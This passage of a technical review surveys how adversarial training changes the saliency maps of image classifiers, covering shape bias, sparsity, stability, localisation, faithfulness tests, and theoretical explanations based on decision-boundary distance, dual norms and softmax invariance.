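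Tsipras and colleagues show that any classifier with at least 99 per cent accuracy on this dataset has at most 19 per cent accuracy under attack, however much data it learns from. The first classifier's gradient spreads evenly over 10,000 features, while the second's has a single non-zero entry, which may help explain why the maps change.

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on real images could raise accuracy when training examples were few, most clearly on handwritten digits. With the full datasets, it lowered accuracy, and stronger attacks during training lowered it further.

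### Shape and texture

In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) found that the saliency maps of robust networks traced objects' outlines, which suggests that these networks recognise shapes. The maps of ordinary networks were noisier. Most of the maps in the paper were made with SmoothGrad, but plain gradients led to the same conclusion.

Zhang and Zhu then tested the idea without using maps. Style transfer repaints a photograph in the style of another picture, which destroys most of the texture but keeps the overall shapes. A network that depends on texture should do badly on the repainted images. Since adversarial training lowers accuracy, they also included an ordinary network, deliberately underfitted so that it was about as inaccurate as the robust ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The figures for repainted images count only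 pictures that the network had classified correctly before repainting.

| Training | Caltech-256 | Caltech-256, repainted | Tiny ImageNet | Tiny ImageNet, repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.3 | 16.8 | 72.0 | 7.3 |
| Ordinary, underfitted | 69.0 | 9.8 | 60.4 | 7.2 |
| Adversarial, smallest ℓ∞ budget | 79.1 | 22.1 | 69.4 | 18.3 |
| Adversarial, largest ℓ∞ budget | 66.4 | 19.8 | 54.4 | 18.8 |

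The underfitted network did no better than the ordinary one on repainted images, so lower accuracy does not explain the result. More surprisingly, the smallest budget worked about as well as the largest. The networks trained with it were hardly robust. Under Zhang and Zhu's test attack, they were right only 1.7 per cent of the time on Caltech-256 and 0.2 per cent on Tiny ImageNet. Yet they depended less on texture, and they lost 4.2 and 2.6 percentage points of ordinary accuracy respectively, compared with about 17 points on both datasets for the largest budget.

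A second test pushed every pixel value towards black or white, which removes fine texture and sharpens edges. Robust networks again lost less accuracy than ordinary ones.

The effect is real but limited, since even the best networks misclassified more than three-quarters of the repainted images. Zhang and Zhu also acknowledge that no procedure separates texture from shape perfectly. A preference for shapes does not mean that a network contains shape detectors. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that the hidden units of robust networks do not strongly favour either shape or texture and mostly detect simple, low-level features.

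### Sparsity

The best-documented effect of adversarial training is that it makes saliency maps more concentrated. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) measured this concentration using the Gini index of integrated gradients, and recorded how much it rose when they switched from ordinary to ℓ∞ adversarial training. They compared this with the effect of ℓ1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and drives many weights to zero. The first three datasets in the table contain images, and the last two contain tabular data on mushrooms and spam emails. Accuracy losses are in percentage points.

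| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, ℓ1 penalty | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

On the two tabular datasets, the ℓ1 penalty did almost as well as adversarial training. The models there were logistic regressions, which have one weight per feature. A weight of zero gives that feature an attribution of zero, so sparse weights give sparse explanations. In a deep network, no single weight determines a pixel's attribution in this way, and the ℓ1 penalty achieved little. Adversarial training must therefore concentrate the attributions of deep networks in some way other than making the weights sparse.

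The gains look small partly because some attributions were already concentrated. Most of an MNIST image is black, and integrated gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network has learned.

Bhusal and colleagues trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with a much larger perturbation budget. The Gini index of integrated gradients rose from 0.61 to 0.71, but accuracy fell by 10.4 points. Chalasani and colleagues got about four-fifths of that gain with about a twentieth of the accuracy loss. Their budget for CIFAR-10 was 1.0, presumably on a scale from 0 to 255, because on a scale from 0 to 1 it would let an attacker turn any image into any other. Bhusal and colleagues' budget of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 25 times as large. The comparison is rough because the two groups ran separate experiments, but it suggests that most of the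 gain in sparsity is possible with little loss of accuracy.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of budgets and found the same pattern. The team trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with five random starts for each budget, and also examined existing ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. At small budgets, accuracy was close to that of ordinary training, but the gradients were already clearly sparser.

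Lunk and colleagues first measured sparsity as the share of gradient entries below a fixed threshold. But adversarial training also makes the gradient smaller overall, and shrinking every entry by the same factor would push more of them under the threshold without concentrating the gradient in fewer entries. They therefore also used Hoyer sparsity, which, like the Gini index, is unaffected by such scaling. Both measures rose with the budget.

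In experiments by Lunk and colleagues, training against ℓ2 attacks did not increase the Hoyer sparsity of saliency maps, and neither did stronger weight decay. The claim that robust networks have sparse maps is therefore safe only for ℓ∞ training.

### Stability

Bhusal and colleagues measured stability on the input side and the output side. When they added noise too weak to change the prediction, the maps of robust networks kept more of their structure than those of ordinary networks on all three datasets, but output-side stability got worse. The table gives their results for plain gradient maps. The third dataset, ImageNette, consists of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and the last row for each dataset shows a remedy they propose.

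| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Gini index (higher is sparser) | Relative output stability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial with smoothing | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
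| CIFAR-10, adversarial with smoothing | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| ImageNette, adversarial with smoothing | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made the maps much sparser, but relative output stability worsened by 9 per cent. On ImageNette, accuracy fell by 25.5 points, while the Gini index rose by only 0.02. The perturbation budget there was only 1/255, so a small budget does not guarantee a small loss of accuracy.

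Bhusal and colleagues take the worse output-side scores to mean that explanations fluctuate while the network's output hardly changes. Part of the worsening could also come from the formula, which divides the relative change in the explanation by the change in the class scores. Adversarial training is meant to keep the class scores steady, so it shrinks the divisor. Suppose a small perturbation changes an ordinary network's map by 20 per cent and its class scores by 0.5, which gives 0.4. If the same perturbation changes a robust network's map by 10 per cent and its class scores by 0.1, the result is 1.0, a worse score even though the map changed half as much.

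This measure also penalises sparse maps because it divides each pixel's change by that pixel's original attribution. Sparse maps have many pixels with attributions near zero, and a change from 0.001 to 0.003 counts as 200 per cent although nobody could see the difference. The worse scores are therefore weaker evidence of erratic explanations than they seem, but they still matter to someone who wants the explanation to change only in proportion to the output.

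The remedy is feature-map smoothing. A feature map is the grid of activations that one channel of a convolutional layer produces. Bhusal and colleagues add a block after the network's first main block of layers, and it works in three steps:

1. Blur each feature map with a Gaussian filter, which replaces every activation with a weighted average of itself and its eight neighbours.
2. Mix the blurred channels with learned weights.
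3. Add the result to the original feature maps.

With A for the feature maps and G for the blur, this is

$$\text{SmoothBlock}(A) = A + \text{Conv}_{1\times 1}\big(G(A)\big)$$

where the 1×1 convolution does the mixing. The original feature maps still pass through, so the network keeps its fine detail. The aim is to damp abrupt differences between neighbouring activations, which Bhusal and colleagues expect to make the input gradient change abruptly too. The block stays in place during adversarial training, so the attacks also have to get past it.

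For plain gradients, smoothing recovered about two-thirds of the lost output-side stability on Fashion-MNIST, about four-fifths on ImageNette and almost none on CIFAR-10. It lowered accuracy on ImageNette by another 4.2 points. It preserved the sparsity on all three datasets and further improved input-side stability. People preferred the smoothed maps.

Other filters gave inconsistent results. A median filter on Fashion-MNIST lowered the output-side score for plain gradients to 10.01, better than the ordinary network's, but raised the score for integrated gradients to 11.94, from 9.19 with adversarial training without smoothing. Moving the Gaussian block deeper into the network made little difference. Smoothing seems to help somewhat, but the right filter depends on the dataset and the type of map, and can't be predicted from the curvature argument that motivated the method.

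### Localisation

Nourelahi and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with nine attribution methods and 12 networks trained on ImageNet. Ten were ordinary and robust versions of five architectures. The other two were trained with AdvProp, which uses both unaltered and adversarial images. For the main tests, they used 2,000 photographs that both versions of an architecture classified correctly. They left out any with more than one marked object or with an object that filled over half the picture, since almost any map would score well on those.

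The attribution methods fall into three groups. The gradient-based group contains plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP, which estimates a pixel's average effect over many combinations of the other pixels. Grad-CAM and its predecessor CAM use the last convolutional layer. LIME, RISE and two methods that search for an influential region alter the image and measure how the model's output changes.

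Robust networks did significantly better with the gradient-based methods, both in the pointing game and in the stricter test of overlapping boxes. They did not differ significantly with the other two groups of methods, probably because those methods never display the gradient at single pixels. Grad-CAM averages gradients over the whole image before using them, and LIME greys out patches, so neither shows the specks that adversarial training removes.

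This weakens one practical argument for adversarial training, because someone who mainly wants to know where the object is can apply Grad-CAM to an ordinary network and keep its accuracy. Averaged over the ten ordinary and robust networks, Grad-CAM passed the box test on 62 per cent of images and plain gradients on 47 per cent, and Grad-CAM takes only slightly longer to compute. The robust versions were less accurate than the ordinary ones by 11.0 points for DenseNet-161, 19.9 for ResNet-50 and 21.5 for MobileNet-v2, with the other networks falling within that range.

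AdvProp offers a better compromise because it can make saliency maps clearer without reducing accuracy. Its two ResNet-50 networks localised objects better than the ordinary ResNet-50 but worse than the robust one. Their accuracy was 77.0 and 77.3 per cent, slightly higher than the ordinary network's 76.2 per cent.

### Why insertion and deletion disagree

The difference in confidence between ordinary and robust networks is enough to make one score better on insertion and the other on deletion, as happened for every group of attribution methods. The ordinary ResNet-50 has an average confidence of 0.89 and the robust one 0.56. If their maps were equally good, so that each probability fell to zero in a straight line as pixels were removed and rose in a straight line as they were restored, the area under the curve in both tests would be 0.445 for the ordinary network and 0.28 for the robust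 one. The robust network would therefore score better on deletion and the ordinary one on insertion, purely because of their different confidences.

The measured scores show much the same pattern as this example. The rank correlation between confidence and deletion score was 0.88 across network averages and 0.78 across individual images. Insertion and deletion scores had a correlation of 0.86. If both tests measured the quality of maps, that correlation would be negative, because a good map should produce a large area in the insertion test and a small area in the deletion test. Both scores correlated at most weakly with the localisation tests. For a photograph of a pay phone, the ordinary and robust versions of GoogLeNet produced nearly identical maps, yet one version scored better on insertion and the other on deletion.

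Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either test to compare networks whose confidence differs. The tests can still compare two attribution methods on the same network, where the starting confidence is the same.

### Faithfulness

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, avoided the confidence problem by measuring the accuracy of freshly trained networks. Their test, DiffROAR, works as follows:

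1. Compute the network's input gradient for every training and test image, and rank the pixels by the size of their gradients.
2. Make a copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k per cent of pixels in each image, with all the others set to zero.
3. Make a second copy that keeps only the bottom k per cent.
4. Train a new network on each copy and measure its test accuracy.
5. Subtract the accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top pixels.

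A random ranking gives zero on average. A positive result means that large gradients mark informative pixels. A negative result means that the map is worse than random, because the pixels it ranks lowest carry more information about the class than those it ranks highest. Retraining also addresses the objection that networks behave strangely on images with holes, since the new networks were trained on such images.

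For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the result was negative when k was below about 40 per cent. On Fashion-MNIST, a simpler ordinary network did no better than a random ranking. An ordinary network's gradients passed the test only on house numbers. Robust networks passed on all four datasets at every level of masking, and larger budgets gave larger margins. With k at 20 per cent, ordinary networks of three other architectures scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, and the robust ones about 15. The robust networks were less accurate on unaltered images, as usual.

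DiffROAR assumes that a new network trained on masked images relies on the same features as the original network, and nobody can check this on photographs. The pattern of kept pixels could also reveal the class if it follows the object's outline, which would favour robust networks. Replacing the removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros left the CIFAR-10 results unchanged.

Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which part of each image mattered. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so both must have relied on the digit. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted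 both the digit and the pattern, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues propose feature leakage as the explanation, meaning that the map for one image also shows features that matter in other images. They tested this by always placing the digit at the top. Maps from ordinary networks trained on those images no longer highlighted the pattern, because no image had a digit in the lower half.

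A smaller example shows how leakage arises. Suppose an input has ten numbers. One of the first five equals the label, 1 or −1, and all the rest are zero. The score

$$S = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

classifies every example correctly, and its gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers, whichever of them carries the label. As a statement about sensitivity this is correct, since changing any of the five would change the score. But a user who reads the gradient as a list of what decided this prediction is wrong about four of them. Shah and colleagues prove that very wide networks with one hidden layer have an optimal solution with this kind of gradient. An ordinary network with 10,000 hidden units did learn to weight all five equally. With adversarial training, the same architecture singled out the number that carried the label.

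Changing the attribution method did not prevent leakage. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, occlusion and two other methods also highlighted the pattern in ordinary networks, but none did so in robust ones. Occlusion covers patches of the image and measures how the output changes, so on BlockMNIST adversarial training improved even a method that alters the image. However, Nourelahi and colleagues found no such benefit for localisation on ImageNet.

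Bhusal and colleagues found more modest gains with ROAD, which does not retrain the network. Their score is the average drop in the network's output as the top-ranked pixels are removed, so higher is better. Adversarial training raised the score for integrated gradients from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette. For plain gradients, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 0.13 on ImageNette. On Fashion-MNIST, both methods scored slightly lower after adversarial training.

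Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers with convolutional or fully connected layers. Nourelahi and colleagues excluded transformers and language models from their study, and Lunk and colleagues still used ResNets in 2026. Bhusal and colleagues name transformers and vision-language models as an important next step, and warn that adversarial training can behave differently at larger scale. The same effects may not appear in models that process text.

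### Clear maps and bad reasons

A map can be sharp, stable and faithful and still show that the network uses the wrong evidence. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on 2,400 photographs to tell melanomas from two kinds of benign skin lesion. Judging by eye, they found that the robust network's maps were sharper and lay mostly within the lesion, and that integrated gradients highlighted variations in colour, which are common in melanomas. The robust network was trained against ℓ2 attacks, and Lunk and colleagues found extra sparsity only with ℓ∞ attacks, so maps can apparently become sharper without that extra sparsity.

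In other photographs, however, the robust network's maps highlighted hairs or dark regions. The network may have used the hairs, in which case the map correctly showed a flaw in the network, or the map may have been misleading. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the budget used in training greatly influenced the map, which makes it harder to know which map to believe. They warn that doctors could become overconfident and fail to seek a second opinion.

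Adversarial training offers little protection against shortcuts like these. It discourages features that a small change to each pixel can erase, but many shortcuts, such as a coloured patch next to a mole or a lawn behind a dog, cover thousands of pixels and survive any such change. In Tsipras and colleagues' artificial dataset, adversarial training selects the strong feature because an attacker cannot easily change it, and it would do so whether that feature represented the dog or the lawn. It also stops the network from using the weak features that an ordinary network would have used as well, so a robust network could depend more on the background than an ordinary one does, and its saliency map would then highlight the background very clearly.

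## Why robustness changes the input gradient

Adversarial training changes a network's saliency maps, although its loss has no term for them. Researchers have offered three explanations, based on an image's distance from the decision boundary, the norm that limits the attacker, and the difference between realistic and unrealistic changes to an image. The explanations are compatible, but each predicts some things that the others don't.

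### Distance from the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, started from a linear classifier that decides by the sign of ⟨x, z⟩, the product of an image x and a weight vector z. Its robustness at x, written ρ(x), is the length of the shortest change e that alters the decision. Such a change must cancel the score, so |⟨e, z⟩| has to be at least |⟨x, z⟩|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |⟨e, z⟩| is at most ‖e‖‖z‖, and it reaches that value when e points along z. The shortest change therefore has length

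$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z\rangle|}{\|z\|} = \|x\| \cdot |\cos\delta|$$

where δ is the angle between x and z. Since z is also the input gradient, this distance depends on how closely the saliency map points in the direction of the image. Etmann and colleagues define the alignment of any classifier with score S as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla S(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla S(x)\|}$$

and for this linear classifier α(x) and ρ(x) are equal. Take the image x = (3, 4), which has length 5:

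| Weights | Angle between image and map | Distance to the boundary | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 37° | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 4)/5 | 0° | 5 | 5 |
| (4, −3)/5 | 90° | 0 | 0 |

The most robust weights for this image are a scaled copy of it, so the saliency map looks like the image. With the weights (4, −3)/5, the decision boundary passes through the image, and the map is orthogonal to the image.

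When the score includes a constant, alignment no longer equals the distance to the boundary. The loan applicant is 0.11 from the boundary, but the alignment is 1.4/3.64 = 0.38 because it leaves out the constant of −1.

Neural networks have many such constants, called biases. With several classes, the boundary also depends on the difference between two scores. Etmann and colleagues approximate the distance to the boundary by treating the network as linear around x, and prove for ReLU networks that this approximate distance ρ̃ satisfies

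$$\tilde\rho(x) \le \alpha(x) + \|x\| \cdot \|\bar g^\dagger - \bar g\| + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|}$$

Here g is the gradient of the predicted class's score, the usual saliency map, and g† is the gradient of that score minus the score of the nearest rival class. Bars mark vectors scaled to length 1, and β† is the biases' contribution to the difference between the two scores. The second term is large when g and g† point in different directions, and the third is large when biases contribute much of the score difference. Alignment is only one of the three terms, so a network can be robust without being well aligned.

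To test the connection, Etmann and colleagues trained networks with gradient penalties of different strengths and measured alignment and distance to the boundary on 1,000 images per network. On ImageNet, median alignment rose with median distance. On MNIST, it rose at first and then levelled off.

Within a single ImageNet network, however, an image's distance from the boundary showed no visible correlation with how well aligned its map was, although the correlation was strong on MNIST. The theory therefore helps to compare networks, but an image that is hard to attack doesn't necessarily have a more trustworthy map.

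Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to how linear the networks were. The product of image and gradient was about 40 per cent of the score difference in the least robust ImageNet networks and almost 100 per cent in the most robust. The penalty apparently made these networks more like the linear example as well as more robust. On MNIST, this percentage began near 100 and fell below 50 at about the point where alignment levelled off.

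Alignment is also an imperfect measure of interpretability, because it depends on how the data are encoded. In the example with weights (0, 1), we could subtract 4 from every image's second value and add 4 to the score. The decisions and the distance of 4 would stay the same, but the image would become (3, 0) and its alignment would drop to 0. A map's alignment also increases when it reproduces irrelevant parts of the image. Alignment does not explain why the robust networks' maps left out the irrelevant pattern on Shah and colleagues' BlockMNIST.

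*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) compares the saliency map with the decision boundary rather than with the image. For a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary everywhere. In a ReLU network, the gradient at x may be perpendicular only to the extension of a distant piece of boundary that is irrelevant to x. Wang and colleagues prove that if the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the map at x differs from the perpendicular at the nearest boundary point by at most λ times the distance to that point.

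On ImageNet, the average difference between these two vectors was 8.48 for an ordinary network, 0.41 for one trained against ℓ2 attacks, and 2.25 and 1.61 for two trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Part of this drop may only reflect shorter gradients, because the measure does not correct for length. Closeness to the boundary's perpendicular also predicted localisation poorly, with correlations from −0.19 to 0.46 across four localisation measures for plain gradients. Still, the idea led to a method that averages an ordinary network's gradients between the image and the nearest boundary point an attack can find. Wang and colleagues report that it localises objects better than earlier attribution methods, without retraining the network.

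### The norm of the attack

The norm used to limit the attacker, not distance to the boundary, explains why ℓ∞ training makes maps sparser and ℓ2 training does not.

The worst attack on a linear classifier with weights w moves the score by ε times the dual norm of the weights:

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} \langle w, \delta\rangle$$

The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, and vice versa. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. We can compare two classifiers whose weights have the same ℓ2 norm, under attacks with a budget of 0.1:

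| Attacker's norm | Damage to the score, weights (1, 1) | Damage to the score, weights (√2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| ℓ2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| ℓ1 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full budget, so each additional non-zero weight gives the attacker more influence over the output. Training against ℓ∞ attacks therefore favours sparse classifiers over dense ones, while training against ℓ2 attacks favours neither.

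Chalasani and colleagues show how this works during training. In a linear classifier with labels y of 1 and −1, the attack changes the loss from g(−y⟨w, x⟩) to

$$g\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\langle w, x\rangle\big)$$

where g is a convex, non-decreasing function such as the logistic loss. They define the strength of a feature as the average of its value times the label, and prove, for groups of features that are independent of the rest once the label is known, that training shrinks the weights of features weaker than the budget. In Tsipras and colleagues' artificial dataset, each weak feature has a strength of 0.03 and the budget is 0.06, so these weights shrink towards zero. The strong feature has a strength of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and its weight can keep growing.

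The same reasoning explains the feature leakage that Shah and colleagues found. In the leakage example, the score x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ has a gradient of 1 for all five numbers, although only one of them carries the label. If that number is 1 and the others are 0, an ℓ∞ attack that can change each number by up to 0.1 lowers the score from 1 to 0.5. Now suppose the network treats any value between −0.1 and 0.1 as 0 and rescales larger values so that 1 still counts as 1. The same attack then lowers the score only to 0.89, and the gradient is zero for the four numbers that do not carry the label. Adversarial training therefore favours removing the leaked features from the network's gradient.

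In a deep network, the input gradient takes the place of the weights, because a smooth function is almost linear over a short distance:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*$$

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) uses this approximation to connect adversarial training with gradient penalties. Against ℓ2 attacks, the added term is the length of the gradient, so adversarial training resembles training with Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalty. However, the approximation may be poor at common budgets. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a change with an ℓ2 length of up to about 1.7, and a deep network may be far from linear over that distance.

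### A theorem on sparse saliency maps

Lunk and colleagues avoid this approximation by proving what happens as the budget shrinks to zero. They consider two-class problems and ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + D_\varepsilon(x_i)\Big] + \lambda W(\theta)$$

where ℓ is the ordinary loss, D_ε(x_i) is the furthest an attacker with budget ε can push the output towards the wrong class, and W is weight decay. The number of examples and the number of neurons grow without limit while ε and λ shrink to zero, slowly enough and in a ratio λ/ε that approaches a positive constant α. The theorem states that the trained networks, or at least a subsequence of them, then converge to a function f that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such functions, minimises

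$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_*\, \mu(x)\, dx + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

Here μ is the density of the data, and [f]_B, the Barron semi-norm, is the smallest weight-decay penalty of any infinitely wide network that represents f. So among functions that predict equally well, training against small ℓ∞ attacks selects one with a small average ℓ1 gradient norm, balanced against the size of the weights. For a linear classifier, the expression reduces to ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, which is similar to a penalty statisticians use to obtain sparse models.

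The theorem fits the observation that small budgets make maps sparser with little loss of accuracy. In the limit of small budgets, training only selects among equally good solutions, so the network loses no predictive performance.

Lunk and colleagues illustrate this choice with points in a plane. Inside a central square, both labels are equally likely, so any boundary there is as good as any other. Ordinary training produced a very irregular boundary in the square. Training against ℓ∞ attacks produced a boundary with parts parallel to the axes, where the gradient has only one non-zero entry. Training against ℓ2 attacks produced a boundary that was about as simple but roughly diagonal.

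The proof does not cover deep networks or more than two classes. Its objective matches standard adversarial training only for certain losses, which don't include cross-entropy, the usual choice. The proof also requires weight decay to shrink along with the budget, but Lunk and colleagues kept weight decay fixed across budgets in their CIFAR-10 experiments.

They measured Hoyer sparsity, which for a gradient v with d entries is

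$$\frac{\sqrt d - \|v\|_1/\|v\|_2}{\sqrt d - 1}$$

Hoyer sparsity is 0 for (1, 1) and 1 for (√2, 0). In two-layer networks that distinguished frogs from ships, it was 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after training with the theorem's objective. In the ResNets, as the ℓ∞ budget increased, Hoyer sparsity rose and the ℓ1 norm of the gradient fell, as the theory suggests.

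The comparison with ℓ2 training on CIFAR-10 is the most informative test. ℓ2 training also changed the ℓ1 norm and accuracy under attack, but Hoyer sparsity fell slightly as the perturbation budget grew. Even with ℓ∞ training, most gradient entries were very small, but very few were exactly zero.

For a picture of a hummingbird, the robust networks' maps for the wrong classes "goldfish" and "tennis ball" were also sparser and more structured, although the theory directly concerns only the map for the correct class.

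### Choosing the attack to shape the map

If the attacker's norm determines which gradients training penalises, a designer can start from the kind of map they want and work back to the attack. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, replace the fixed budget with a cost h(δ) that the attacker pays for each perturbation. To a first approximation,

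$$\max_\delta\big[L(x+\delta) - h(\delta)\big] \approx L(x) + h^\star\big(\nabla_x L(x)\big), \qquad h^\star(v) = \sup_\delta\big[\langle\delta, v\rangle - h(\delta)\big]$$

The function h* is h's Fenchel conjugate, which generalises the dual norm. The designer chooses the penalty h* for the map and trains against an attacker whose perturbations incur the corresponding penalty h.

| Limit or cost for the attacker | Penalty on the gradient | Intended map |
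|---|---|---|
| Each pixel changes by at most ε | ε times the ℓ1 norm | Few pixels |
| Each patch changes by at most ε in ℓ2 length | ε times the sum of the patches' ℓ2 lengths | Few connected patches |
| Changes up to ε₁ per pixel are free, larger ones have a quadratic cost | ε₁ times the ℓ1 norm plus ε₂ times the squared ℓ2 norm (elastic net) | Few pixels, more stable |
| Quadratic cost, lower where experts did not look | Squared gradient, weighted towards those areas | Close to where experts looked |

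Gong and colleagues tested the first three on ImageNette. DiffROAR is the difference in accuracy between new networks trained on the top-ranked pixels and those trained on the bottom-ranked pixels.

| Training | DiffROAR (percentage points) | Gini index | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.81 | 0.47 | 89.0% |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.01 | 2.95 | 0.57 | 90.5% |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.10 | 1.97 | 0.66 | 78.9% |
| Patches, ε = 0.10 | 2.57 | 0.50 | 86.8% |
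| Patches, ε = 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 83.8% |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.05 | 3.24 | 0.57 | 87.7% |

The weakest ℓ1 version improved all three measures. Strengthening it made the maps even sparser, but removed most of the gain in DiffROAR and reduced accuracy by more than ten points. Choosing the setting by sparsity alone would therefore select one of the worst networks in the table. The elastic net was also the most stable when Gong and colleagues retrained networks with a different random start and a tenth of the training data replaced.

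They also used artificial images in which they knew which region distinguished the classes. Adversarial training with the ℓ1 penalty raised the share of that region the maps highlighted from 44 to 65 per cent, and the share of highlighted pixels inside it from 16 to 31 per cent. These figures come from a simplified scoring that counted the rest of the object as background. The original scoring had separate levels for the object and its distinguishing features, and under it the ℓ1 version scored slightly worse than ordinary training on both measures.

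For the fourth penalty, Gong and colleagues used an existing collection of bird photographs with maps of where experts had looked. The overlap between the top 5 per cent of pixels in the saliency maps and in the experts' maps rose from 33 to 51 per cent, while accuracy fell from 67.6 to 65.0 per cent. In this experiment, the researchers departed from the theory by changing the important pixels in the direction that lowers the loss, because this worked better.

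If the first-order approximation is good, adding the gradient penalties directly to the loss should have almost the same effect as these attacks. In practice, this did not produce structured maps. Gong and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of minimising such a loss, but another possibility is that the attacks do something useful that the approximation misses.

### What softmax leaves undetermined

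The remaining explanation starts from a puzzle about ordinary networks. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that training hardly constrains the gradient of a class score. A classifier converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{S_i(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

Adding the same function h(x) to every score multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by e^{h(x)}, so the probabilities stay the same. But every class's saliency map, if computed from the scores, changes by the gradient of h. If h is 100 times the brightness of the top-left pixel, every map shows a bright spot in that corner. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with Grad-CAM. In an altered network, maps computed from the scores kept highlighting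 the upper left corner, but maps computed from the probabilities did not change.

Adversarial training does not remove this freedom, because attacks on the loss also depend only on the probabilities. The trick does not change the gradient of the loss, but that gradient can still be misleading. For example, in one dimension, adding 0.001 · sin(10,000x) to the loss changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10.

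Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that real networks' maps have structure because the scores act as a rough model of what the images in each class look like. If e^{S_i(x)} is proportional to the probability density of images in class i, the gradient of S_i gives the direction in which a small change makes the image more typical of that class. Maps should then look better when this implicit model is more accurate.

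To test this, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one network with score matching, a penalty that improves the implicit model, another with a penalty that makes it worse, and a third with a gradient penalty. They then generated images by following each network's gradients from random noise, and recorded how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

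| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Implicit model made worse | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The maps looked noisiest in the network whose implicit model Srinivas and Fleuret had made worse, and clearest with score matching and the gradient penalty. The gradient penalty gave the most recognisable images even though it does not refer to the distribution of images, and they could not explain why.

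Srinivas and Fleuret also found that maps from the gradient-penalised and score-matched networks were better than the ordinary network's own maps at identifying pixels the ordinary network did not need. This is a problem for anyone who uses such maps as explanations, because a good-looking map may describe the images more than the network it came from. They advise avoiding score gradients for interpretation where possible.

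### Realistic and unrealistic changes

Most combinations of pixel values look like noise. Researchers think realistic images lie near a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, in the space of all possible images. Thickening a pen stroke keeps an image near this surface, while scattering specks over the image moves it away.

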